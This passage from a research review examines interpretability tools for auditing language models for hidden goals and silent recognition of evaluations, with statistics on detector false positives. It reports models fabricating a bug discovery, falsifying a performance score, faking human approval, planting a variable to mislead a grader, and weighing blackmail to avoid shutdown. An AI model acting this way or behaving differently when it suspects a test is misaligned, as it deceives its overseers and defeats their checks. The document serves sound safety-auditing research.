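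The agent was partly responsible for the problem. When one model wrote code that worked only on the test cases, the autoencoder found features for competitive programming, which are closely related to the behaviour. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the specific habit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces relevant evidence but the agent fails to turn it into the right hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same readouts.

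### Tests that separate a goal from its residue

The most direct test is ablation. In a secret-word model, an auditor could remove "moon" while the model gives hints. If the hints stop pointing to the moon, the model was using the concept. If removing it during a multiplication makes no difference, as expected, the auditor can treat its presence there as residue. Comparing the two cases matters because removing a trace can also affect how well a model predicts text.

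Nanda points out that J-lens directions are noisy approximations, so removing one may take out only a fraction of the concept and leave the behaviour intact. Removal can also change a long answer just because the model writes the removed word less often. A positive result is therefore more convincing when the behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, doesn't involve writing the removed word.

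A trace of training can also drive behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on suitable reflections, never on acting differently in the tasks. Afterwards it behaved better even without the interruption, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in its J-space. When they removed these words, most of the improvement disappeared. Showing that a concept is left over from training therefore does not show that it is harmless.

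Control models can help distinguish a model's objective from the subject of its training. The version of the cheating model trained only on the documents is an imperfect control, and it shows how much of the signal can appear without training on the coding tasks. A better control would be trained on documents that describe the same ways to cheat but state that the model avoids them. Another would be trained on the same coding tasks after researchers had closed the loopholes. If "secretly" were equally strong in these models, it would reflect the subject of the training and would not be evidence of intent.

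Researchers can also vary whether the suspected goal applies. Wang and colleagues built medical models with biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and tested them on pairs of cases that differed only in the detail that triggers the bias. They tested the models' behaviour, but the same pairs would also work for testing readouts. A concept that guides the biased decision should be stronger when the detail is present, while a constant trace of training should be equally strong in both cases.

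Finally, a reading method should work on model organisms whose training leaves less of a trace for it to rely on, such as those trained on mixed data or within a normal stage of training. Suppose researchers rebuild the reward-seeking model in this way, and the new version exploits its reward model as much as before. If "reward" no longer appears on multiplication problems, it was probably left over from the original training. If it still appears whenever the model can exploit a bias, and removing it stops the exploitation, the auditor has good evidence that the concept guides the model's behavior.

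## Unspoken recognition of tests and unspoken deception

Auditors of a model trained for release have no implanted flaw to check their findings against, and the model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Developers usually check for such recognition by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this is clearly a test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that show why this is not enough. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised evaluations 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated without being asked 11.0 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 did so only 2.3 per cent of the time.

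A drop in such remarks could therefore mean that a model recognises fewer tests, or that it mentions fewer of the tests it recognises. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in its system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report it published with the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the passage and predicts that later versions will recognise tests better but mention them less, partly because they will no longer need deliberate reasoning to recognise them.

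### The blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the emails. During the messages about the affair, the lens listed "leverage", "scandal" and the first part of "blackmail". When the shutdown was announced, the lens listed "threat", "survival" and "preservation". Just before the model answered, the list included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

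Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 unmodified runs, although an auditor could easily read these words as a sign that it was preparing to. The words show that it had recognised the opportunity and the threat, as any attentive reader would, but not what it had decided to do.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To find out whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers collected 28 words and word fragments that clearly referred to an artificial situation, such as "scenario", "simulation" and "mock". They removed the J-lens directions for all 28 at every token position, across the layers where the J-space has meaningful contents. They then ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

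In 71 per cent of runs without the ablation, the model stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. With the ablation, it did so in 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7 per cent). In those 13 runs, it treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only option. In most of the others, it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. Recognising the test was therefore not the only reason for its good behaviour.

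In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda objects that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing certain words. What a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. If it can't write "this is a test", it may go on to act as if the situation were real, even if its unspoken assessment hasn't changed. Nanda thinks deleting the same words from the model's output vocabulary could also have greatly reduced how often it wrote that it was being tested.

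Nanda still expects that part of the effect is real, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of 180 runs where it did not mention a test. If blackmail had been as likely in those runs as in the ablated ones, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been about 2 per cent. This estimate treats the runs as independent, but they come from only six prompts, so the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. A better control would block the words in the output and leave the activations unchanged.

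Gurnee and colleagues also found a sparse autoencoder feature that affects how often the model recognises the test. The passages that activated it most were about subjects such as bismuth-209 and the Hubble constant, so an auditor might have labelled it "technical writing". When the researchers applied the J-lens to the feature's direction, the top words included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was active on hoaxes and April Fools' papers, as well as on the blackmail prompt. When the researchers steered against it, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. They did not build this direction from output words, so Nanda's objection applies less directly, though the lens shows that the direction also makes words like "fake" more likely. The result concerns only what the model said about the scenario, not whether it attempted blackmail.

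### Fabricated results and false claims

In audits of other Claude models, Anthropic found cases where the readout suggested an explanation that was not obvious from the text. In one, an auditing agent told Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about, and the model looked up recent interpretability research. The agent returned fake search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 did not mention these claims and instead reported made-up research progress.

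Inside the search results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had identified them as a prompt injection. From the transcript alone, the model might seem to be protecting its developer. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, the lens listed "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure" at the question mark.

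Nanda was very impressed by this case because he would not have thought of a prompt injection on first reading the transcript. The lens was a good source of hypotheses here. But the explanation is incomplete, since distrust of the search results would explain why the model ignored them but not why it invented others. The researchers also did not remove "fake" or "injection" from the activations to see whether the model would then report the search results.

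In three cases from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model itself did the faking:

- In an internal coding session, the model failed to find a bug in the core of an operating system, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" at the verb "add", before its own text contained any word related to deception. "Fake" remained in the readout while the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt.
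- Asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that held the score. The lens listed "manipulation" as it typed the false figures, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit.
- The model had a subagent, a second model working under it, approve an action, and then used the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.

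A person who read these transcripts closely could discover the misconduct without the lens. The readout helps to judge whether the model made an innocent mistake or represented what it was doing as fake. It does not settle the question, because "fake" also describes the file or message the model was producing. All three transcripts contain misconduct, so they do not show how often the same words appear in innocent ones. Nanda considers these cases only circumstantial evidence that the lens could help to monitor for hidden deception.

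Another Opus 4.6 transcript shows how a false positive could arise. The model silently corrected a tool's wrong result, as in the case of 491 and 492, but the lens had listed "hiding" before the tool returned anything. The researchers attribute the word to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private. The lens listed "secret" after the wrong result arrived, which is more suggestive of deception, but the system prompt could also explain it.

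### Reasoning about a grader

During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a false statement in a transcript from the model's training. The model had been told to complete a task without using macros, which are short commands that stand for longer pieces of code, but it used one anyway. At the top of its script, it defined a variable called "No_macro_used" and set it to "True". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions of its activations contained explicit reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model wrote none of this in its output.

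The variable's claim is false whatever the model was thinking, so an auditor can detect it without an NLA. The NLA adds a motive, which is the part most at risk of confabulation, because a language model that detected a forbidden macro and a variable denying it could easily guess that someone wanted to fool a grader.

A simpler experiment tests whether unspoken reasoning about reward can affect an answer. When asked for an odd number, Opus 4.6 gave even numbers only if the system prompt included a reward formula. With the formula present, the NLA descriptions mentioned both the reward and a suspicion of an alignment test, and suggested that the model had not yet settled on an odd or even answer.

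The steering in this experiment is more convincing than the edit that changed a rabbit into a mouse, because the researchers did not write the new answer into the descriptions. They applied the steering direction only at the bracket that closed the formula, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. Every answer was still a number, so the steering did not make the model incoherent. The result is evidence that the reward influenced the choice, but not that the model suspected a test, because the edit did not change the part of the description about suspecting a test. We can also infer little from it about Mythos Preview, a different model in a more complicated situation.

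Anthropic later looked for unspoken awareness of grading across many training episodes. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the findings from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In coding environments with a high risk of gaming the grader, about 24 per cent of episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and the awareness was actively exploitative in 6 per cent. The model almost never stated this awareness. According to the summary, the awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through hedging or repeated assurances of transparency, but not the code itself. These rates are only as accurate as the interpretability tools used to measure them.

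### Giving the readouts to an auditing agent

Researchers read most of these transcripts by hand, which is impractical for large audits. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI agent could use the J-lens to assess claims about what a model had represented. They used 18 claims about six Opus 4.6 transcripts, such as whether the model represented a user as Russian before it reached the word "vodka". The investigator agents, also built on Opus 4.6, could request a readout at any token. Some received NLA descriptions, some SAE features, and others the top 25 J-lens words at one layer. A judge scored each assessment out of ten, with half the points for the right answer and half for the quality of the evidence. The researchers ran each investigation ten times.

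The agent with the J-lens did about as well as the agent with the NLA on four transcripts. These were the blackmail test, the couplet about the carrot, the rigged arithmetic tool and a geometry problem in which the model kept deriving the correct answer, 24, but gave 48. Overall, the J-lens agent did modestly better than the agent with SAE features, which is a good result for a method that takes so little compute.

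The J-lens did much worse on the two remaining transcripts. In the odd-number experiment, it scored 4.5 against the NLA's 10.0. One claim concerned whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected an evaluation. The lens listed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called suggestive but far from conclusive. That assessment seems sensible. Nanda suggests that reward hacking may be hard to express in single words, since "reward" on its own is ambiguous.

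On the transcript with the Russian reply, the scores were 6.0 and 9.9. The lens listed no words specific to Russian before "vodka", so the agent answered that the model had not represented the user as Russian at that point. The researchers marked this wrong because they had taken the correct answers from the NLA study. This scoring favours the NLA, because a disagreement counts against the lens even if the NLA is mistaken. Here, however, the faulty training data that Anthropic later found independently supports the NLA. The lens probably missed a concept that it should be able to name, perhaps because the agent saw only one layer.

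The task was also easier than a real audit because the researchers gave the agent specific claims to check, whereas an auditor usually has to think of them first. The results therefore show that an agent can interpret these readouts on six transcripts that researchers had already found interesting, when it knows what to look for.

### Measuring awareness across whole evaluations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. In one run of the blackmail test, the model's reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". For the estimate, they sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding tool calls, and produced a description at each one. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness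 of an evaluation. Two researchers checked 186 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 97 per cent.

The researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. Two of 50 transcripts from ordinary internal coding sessions met this criterion, both conversations about designing evaluations. They treated this 4 per cent rate as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it was being tested. Only on the blackmail test did it say so in more than 5 per cent of transcripts.

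Two transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a rate slightly above 5 per cent on any one evaluation means little. The judge's criteria are also debatable. The judge counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a well-known set of difficult science questions), but not a description of an Indian chemistry exam. A model could recognise the style of a benchmark question and still assume that an ordinary user had copied it.

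#### Checks by steering and rewriting

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when this belief should change. They built a steering direction from the difference between a prompt with a statement that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without it. Adding this direction while the model answered raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. On some of these evaluations, the model never mentioned a test. But the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA could be detecting what they had just added. The check shows that the NLA can detect such a signal when it is present, but not that the signal is present in the unmodified model whenever the NLA indicates it.

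The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. In one GPQA question, the model originally had to identify a compound from laboratory data by choosing one of four lettered options. In the rewrite, a user had just made the compound and wanted to know which of the four it was. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were small enough to be noise. This is better evidence because the researchers changed only the text. Still, the NLA could be detecting how much the text resembles a benchmark, even if the model hasn't drawn any conclusion from it.

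*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveys open models on scenarios that tempt an AI agent to misbehave, and reports almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of them. Awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was, so realistic wording may be the wrong thing to change. Removing instructions that told the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

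#### Why the measure is relative

The percentages depend on an arbitrary decision to sample 50 tokens and accept a single positive among them, so a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that a model is 20 per cent confident it is in a test, or that it recognised exactly one test in five. The rate can also be too low. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model stated it, since the statement was usually a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of the tokens next to it did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

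A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, as the AI Security Institute did. The researchers prefer an NLA because the question could prompt the model to connect clues it had not connected while answering, and because a deceptive model could lie. They suggest that an NLA has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it receives a single activation instead of the whole transcript.

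#### A score from the J-lens

Gurnee and colleagues repeated these checks with their own score for evaluation awareness. The score is the average log-probability that the J-lens gives to "fictional" and "simulation", minus the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". Steering changed this score in the expected direction on all six evaluations. Rewriting the prompts lowered it on all eleven, and the difference was statistically significant on eight.

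The score separated tests from real use less well. Of the 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than internal coding sessions and only 10 scored higher than ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Opus 4.6 may not recognise the other six as tests. The two words are also a crude indicator, because "fictional" can appear when a user discusses a novel. The researchers present the score only as a proof of concept and suggest adding more words and a model that filters out such cases.

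Nanda finds these results fairly impressive but not conclusive. If the J-lens showed awareness of being tested during an evaluation and the model's output did not mention it, he would think it moderately more likely that the model had recognised the test.

### A model that marks its answers

Testing these methods directly requires knowing which prompts the model recognised as tests. One way to find out is to train a model to leave a sign when it recognises one. *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* describes a short project at the UK's AI Security Institute with models that other researchers had trained to believe they should use type hints when being evaluated. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of data a function expects. If such a model uses more of them than usual without mentioning a test, it may have recognised one silently. However,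 this sign appears only in code.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that can mark any answer with a sign that it believes it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company called Guild AI. In the documents, the company's X100 models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. After this training, Qwen used the marker but also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers had another model edit these remarks out of Qwen's reasoning, then trained Qwen to imitate the edited versions and prefer them to the originals. In most of their experiments, a system prompt also told the organism that it was an X100 model.

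#### What the marker records

The organism added the marker to nearly all its answers on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and to about 15 per cent on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Its use of the marker depended on more than the format of a question, since direct statements about its situation also changed the rate. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5 to 94 per cent when the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 per cent on every dataset tested.

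But the marker mainly records recognition that a prompt looks like a test question. The organism tended to mark prompts that the original Qwen model had described that way (a correlation of 0.42). It was slightly less likely to mark prompts where the original model had suspected that the user was testing it (−0.09). On agent tasks, including scenarios like the blackmail test, the marker was almost absent, and telling the organism that it was being evaluated made little difference. We can therefore learn little from these results about the suspicion that Sonnet 4.5 expressed when it called the blackmail scenario "clearly a test of my ethics".

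#### How well the tools predicted it

The researchers tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before the organism wrote it. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readouts and an activation oracle. They built them all on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the marker meant. They asked the oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment, and compared the oracle's scores for the two answers.

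All three approaches worked best just before the organism began its reasoning. The table gives the AUC at that point for the best version of each.

| Dataset | Linear probe | J-lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added signs of a test) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
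| Triggers (harmful agent tasks with hints of a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

On Triggers, none of the three did measurably better than guessing, and the probe also failed on EvalAwareBench. The J-lens was best overall, but with an AUC of 0.717, it would rank a marked case below an unmarked one about 28% of the time.

The BBH results are misleading because each prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the marker with an AUC of 0.973. A method could therefore score well by detecting the word, without finding any sign that the organism recognised a test. Without BBH, the medians for the same three methods fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the J-lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

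Even these figures are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best versions after seeing the results on the same datasets. For the oracle, they chose from 18 versions. When they switched off its special training and again picked the best of 18, the original Qwen model reached a median of 0.580, so the training added little.

One direction predicted the marker poorly, but steering with it still changed how often the marker appeared. Other researchers had built the direction by contrasting prompts that told a model it was talking to a real user with prompts that told the model it was talking to an evaluator. Its median AUC was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Yet steering towards evaluation raised the marker rate on HarmBench from 5 to 41 per cent, and steering towards deployment cut the rate on WildChat from 15 to 1 per cent. An auditor who discarded every direction that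 failed as a detector would therefore have discarded one that affects the behaviour.

#### Limits and a more favourable result

The study used one organism and one training method. The organism's marker also signals that the model has recognised a test, so the recognition isn't completely hidden, which should make detection easier. But training the organism not to discuss tests may have changed how it represents them, which would make tools built on the original model less effective. The organism could also have learned to attach the marker to certain question formats without forming any belief about being tested, and then there would be less for the tools to find.

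Montoya, Haskins and Adams obtained better results in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* with models trained to use type hints in evaluations. They repeatedly resampled parts of the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of a test. A Nemotron model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in contexts resembling an evaluation than in matched contexts resembling real use. The difference was 65 points for a smaller Qwen3.5 model. Linear probes trained on examples unrelated to coding still worked on the models' answers, with AUCs of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5.

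The two studies tested their tools on different tasks, which may explain much of the disagreement. Montoya and colleagues contrasted coding prompts that resembled an evaluation with prompts that resembled real use, and a probe can tell these apart by responding to differences in the text. Donnelly and colleagues asked which prompts within a single dataset the organism would mark. An auditor who examines transcripts from one safety test faces this second kind of task, because every transcript comes from a test and the auditor wants to know when the model noticed.

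## How many detections are false

Suppose "test" appears in a readout and an auditor reports that the model has recognised an evaluation. People would call the report a false positive in at least four situations, and each needs a different check.

A detected concept may not be in the activation. Models that describe activations often make up details, but much simpler methods can also find things that aren't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations still correlated with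 whether the review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance, probably because even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

An auditor may draw the wrong inference from a correct readout when the concept is present for an innocent reason. The two ordinary coding sessions that an NLA flagged for test awareness were conversations about designing evaluations, and "fictional" appears in the J-lens readout during harmless role-play.

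The auditor's prompt may also have put the concept in the model's activations. A model told not to think of a bridge represents the bridge mainly because the instruction names it, and asking a model whether this is a test likewise leads it to represent the concept of a test.

Finally, the model may represent the concept without acting on it. Sood examined two NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* and found that their descriptions can mention an influence on the model but don't show whether it changed the outcome. For example, a model could recognise a test and still give the same answer it would have given otherwise.

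A detector can correctly identify a concept in a model's activations even when the model has no hidden goal related to it. Its false-positive rate therefore means little until the auditor has said whether a false positive is an error about the activations or about a hidden goal.

### When bad cases are rare

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, use Bayes' rule to work out how often an alarm is right, a quantity known as precision:

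precision = *TPR* × π / (*TPR* × π + *FPR* × (1 − π))

Here π is the share of cases that are bad, *TPR* is the share of bad cases the detector catches, and *FPR* is the share of innocent cases it flags.

Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 4 per cent of innocent ones. If 1 transcript in 100 is bad, then in a set of 10,000 the detector catches 80 of the 100 bad ones and wrongly flags 396 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so about 17 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only 1 in 1,000 is bad, it catches 8 and wrongly flags about 400, so about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. For half its alarms to be correct in the second case, it could flag only about 0.08 per cent of innocent transcripts, a fiftieth as many. These numbers are invented, although the 4 per cent matches the NLA's 2 in 50, and nobody knows how common hidden goals are.

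A probe with a high AUC can still miss most cases of falsification when its threshold is set to keep false detections rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsification by AI agents. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns in a conversation, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. With the threshold set to flag 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent.

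The false alarm rate is also measured per turn, while the catch rate is measured per run. An innocent run with ten neutral turns therefore has ten chances of a false alarm. If the turns were independent, about 18 per cent of such runs would have at least one false alarm at the 2 per cent setting.

### Searching many places

False flags also accumulate across tokens. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of tokens, the chance of at least one false flag among 50 independent tokens is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9 per cent. If the auditor reads ten layers at each token, there are 500 chances for a false flag, and the probability of at least one rises to about 39 per cent. Errors at neighbouring tokens and layers tend to occur together, so the real figures would be lower. An auditor who flags whole transcripts should measure the error rate on whole transcripts.

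Searching for more words produces more false detections. As a crude model, suppose each top-25 list were a random draw from a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, about the size of Qwen's. Any given word would appear on a given list only 0.016 per cent of the time, but an auditor who looked for any of 28 words, in ten layers at 50 tokens, would find at least one about 90 per cent of the time. Real readouts aren't random, so words related to the topic appear far more often than they would in random draws, and unrelated words far less often.

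In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues chose the 28 words they removed in the blackmail test from those that had already appeared among the top 20 somewhere in the six prompts. This was sensible for removing whatever recognition was there, but using the same prompts as evidence that such words appear would be circular, because every word on the list was selected from words that had appeared in them. The list also includes "testing", "experiments" and "benchmark", which come up in plenty of ordinary technical work.

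The choice of words can greatly change a result. On the model that marks its answers when it recognises a test, Donnelly and colleagues got a median AUC of 0.531 from the J-lens with Anthropic's readout scoring method, and 0.717 with a longer word list. An auditor who tries many lists and reports the best one will overstate how well the lens works.

The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence from each check when there are many. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent over 500 checks, the simplest correction allows each check a rate of 0.01 per cent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* left out such a correction on purpose, and says it would probably remove the correlations the paper found between a BERT model with random weights and film reviews. Other false findings survive the correction because the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random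 network. Researchers have to catch those by running the same analysis on a network that can't have the property being tested for.

### A test on silently followed hints

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda attributes the "many false positives" expected from the J-lens partly to errors in the method and partly to people misreading it, and asks for more data on how often they happen. A reader replied with figures in a forum comment. These are unconfirmed, but they are among the few that address the question directly.

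The commenter applied Neuronpedia's J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to a model organism that can follow a hint in the question without mentioning it. The commenter knew which answers the hints had influenced and had preregistered the analysis. On held-out data, the lens had an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that only counts words in the text, giving rare ones more weight. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance, so the test did not establish that the lens is better than counting words.

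As a control, the commenter removed the hints from the questions but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The model can't follow a removed hint, so a detector that responds only to hint-following should score 0.5. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance performance and concludes that the expected false positives did not appear.

However, the interval excludes 0.5, so the lens seems to have detected something about the questions themselves, such as their difficulty. A model may rely more on a hint when it can't answer the question without it. A blog post, *Reasoning Model Activations May Encode Hint Influence That Chain-of-Thought Doesn't Reveal*, raises the same possibility about its own probes, which used activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether a hint would influence the answer, with an AUC of 0.749. The post proposes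 training probes on the unhinted questions. If those do about as well, the original probes were detecting difficulty.

The commenter's figures also don't show whether Nanda was right, because the number of innocent cases a detector flags depends on its threshold, and the commenter didn't give one.

### Detecting hidden intentions from text alone

Word counting is a weak baseline for text-based methods. Srivastav and colleagues tested language models as judges of hidden intentions, meaning undisclosed agendas in a model's answers, such as promoting a product or playing on the user's emotions. They had models produce answers with and without such agendas in ten categories. The task was easier than a real audit because the agendas were expressed overtly and each answer was a single turn.

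When the researchers told GPT-4.1 which agenda to look for, it missed 12 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of innocent answers. When they asked it only whether any hidden intention was present, it missed 20 per cent and wrongly flagged 19 per cent. The table shows the error rates of four judges in this harder setting. The last column gives the precision calculated from those rates, assuming that 1 answer in 100 is bad.

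| Judge | Bad answers missed | Innocent answers flagged | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1% |

None of these judges would be much use by itself where bad answers are rare. o3, whose alarms were the most reliable, missed over half the bad answers. Giving GPT-4.1 the definitions of all ten categories reduced its misses to 9 per cent but raised its false alarms to 29 per cent. Stronger models are now available and may do better, though GPT-5.4 was not a clear improvement on GPT-4.1.

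A model can also get more out of a text than it reports when someone asks it. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, instructed a small model to harbour a secret desire to harm the user while behaving helpfully. Amram removed any answers that gave this away, then had the corresponding base model score each remaining answer under two descriptions of the assistant:

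Λ = log *P*(answer | description A) − log *P*(answer | description B)

In description A, the assistant secretly wants to harm the user, and description B is neutral. A positive Λ means the answer is more likely under A. One answer usually carries little information, so Amram summed Λ over 30 answers. The total separated the secretly harmful model from an ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. GPT-4.1, when asked directly, had an AUC of 0.48, and the model that wrote the answers had an AUC of 0.36.

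Given this result, a method that reads activations might beat a prompted judge without finding anything beyond what is in the text, because the judge may have missed evidence there. In *AgentDecept*, for example, a probe detected falsification by Gemini. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed Gemini's transcripts, so whatever it found must have been in the transcripts.

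Amram's method also produces false positives. With the vaguer description "The assistant has a hidden intention", extended by a sentence or so, it detected the secretly harmful model just as well, but it also flagged a model whose only instruction was to love owls, with an AUC of 1.00. The vague description mostly detected that the model had received some instruction, so an auditor has to name specific suspicions. When Amram gave the method six possible instructions to choose from, it picked the right one 56 per cent of the time from 30 answers, compared with 17 per cent for guessing.

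The scores also exaggerate the strength of the evidence. In a comparison with a secretly friendly model, one answer from the harmful model scored 0.7, meaning it was about twice as likely under the harmful description. Thirty such answers would imply implausible odds of more than a billion to one. Amram found that an auditor can correct the scores by sampling the audited model under each hypothesis, but not by borrowing a correction from another model. The intentions in this study came from an instruction in the prompt, and an intention learned in training might leave different signs in the text.

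### Misses

An auditor learns less from the absence of an alarm when the detector misses more bad cases. If 1 case in 100 is bad and the detector catches 80 per cent of the bad cases, the absence of an alarm lowers the probability that a case is bad from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. If the detector catches only half, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent.

Auditors could catch a much smaller share of real hidden goals than of the cases researchers have tested. One reason is that the J-lens can name only single tokens. In Nanda's example, a model's vocabulary has a separate token for each digit. The model may well have a direction for twenty-two, but the lens has no single token for it. An auditor can also read the wrong layer, as the NLA tests on the reward-seeking model showed.

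Practised behaviour is harder to deal with because it might bypass the J-space. According to Nanda, a concept has one consistent direction because many parts of the model need to write and read it. If only one part writes a concept and only one other part reads it, they can use a direction that the rest of the model doesn't use. A habit that training has reinforced thousands of times might work this way.

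Miss rates are also hard to carry over from one model to another. Szablewski and colleagues found that models with the same quirk can differ greatly in how readable it is. Training can also weaken such detectors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that changes to the training data removed most of the readable traces. Reading more tokens and layers should reduce misses but increase false alarms.

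### A defensible procedure

An audit can start with an open search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, and Nanda recommends using the J-lens this way at the start of an investigation. Once the search raises a suspicion, the auditor should write down which words, layers, token positions and threshold will count as a detection, then test these criteria on transcripts not used in the search.

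*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses the J-lens to test a specific question, whether a model represents the truth while it lies about a customer's entitlement. Each of the 16 pairs of records has one customer who is entitled to something and one who isn't. The readout is the lens's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", averaged over layers from about 50 to 90 per cent of the model's depth. The researchers measure it at the entitlement entry in the record, at the end of the customer's question and at the first word of the answer. Comparing the two customers under the same deceptive instructions tests whether the readout follows the facts, and comparing honest and deceptive instructions for the same customer tests whether it follows the instructions. Fixing the words, layers, positions and comparisons leaves little room to find a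 suspicious word by luck.

#### Innocent models and text readers

The next step is to run the same test on models and transcripts that lack the suspected property. A version of the model trained without the objective is the best control, as it was for "reward" and "bias". The control transcripts should include some that mention the concept, such as conversations about designing tests, because those are the most likely to produce false alarms.

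It takes many innocent cases to show that false alarms are rare. If a detector raises no alarm on 50 innocent cases, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, an auditor would need about 3,000 innocent cases without an alarm. Where that is impractical, the auditor can at least shuffle the labels to see how well the method scores by chance. The probability that the real score beats all 20 scores from random shuffles by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent.

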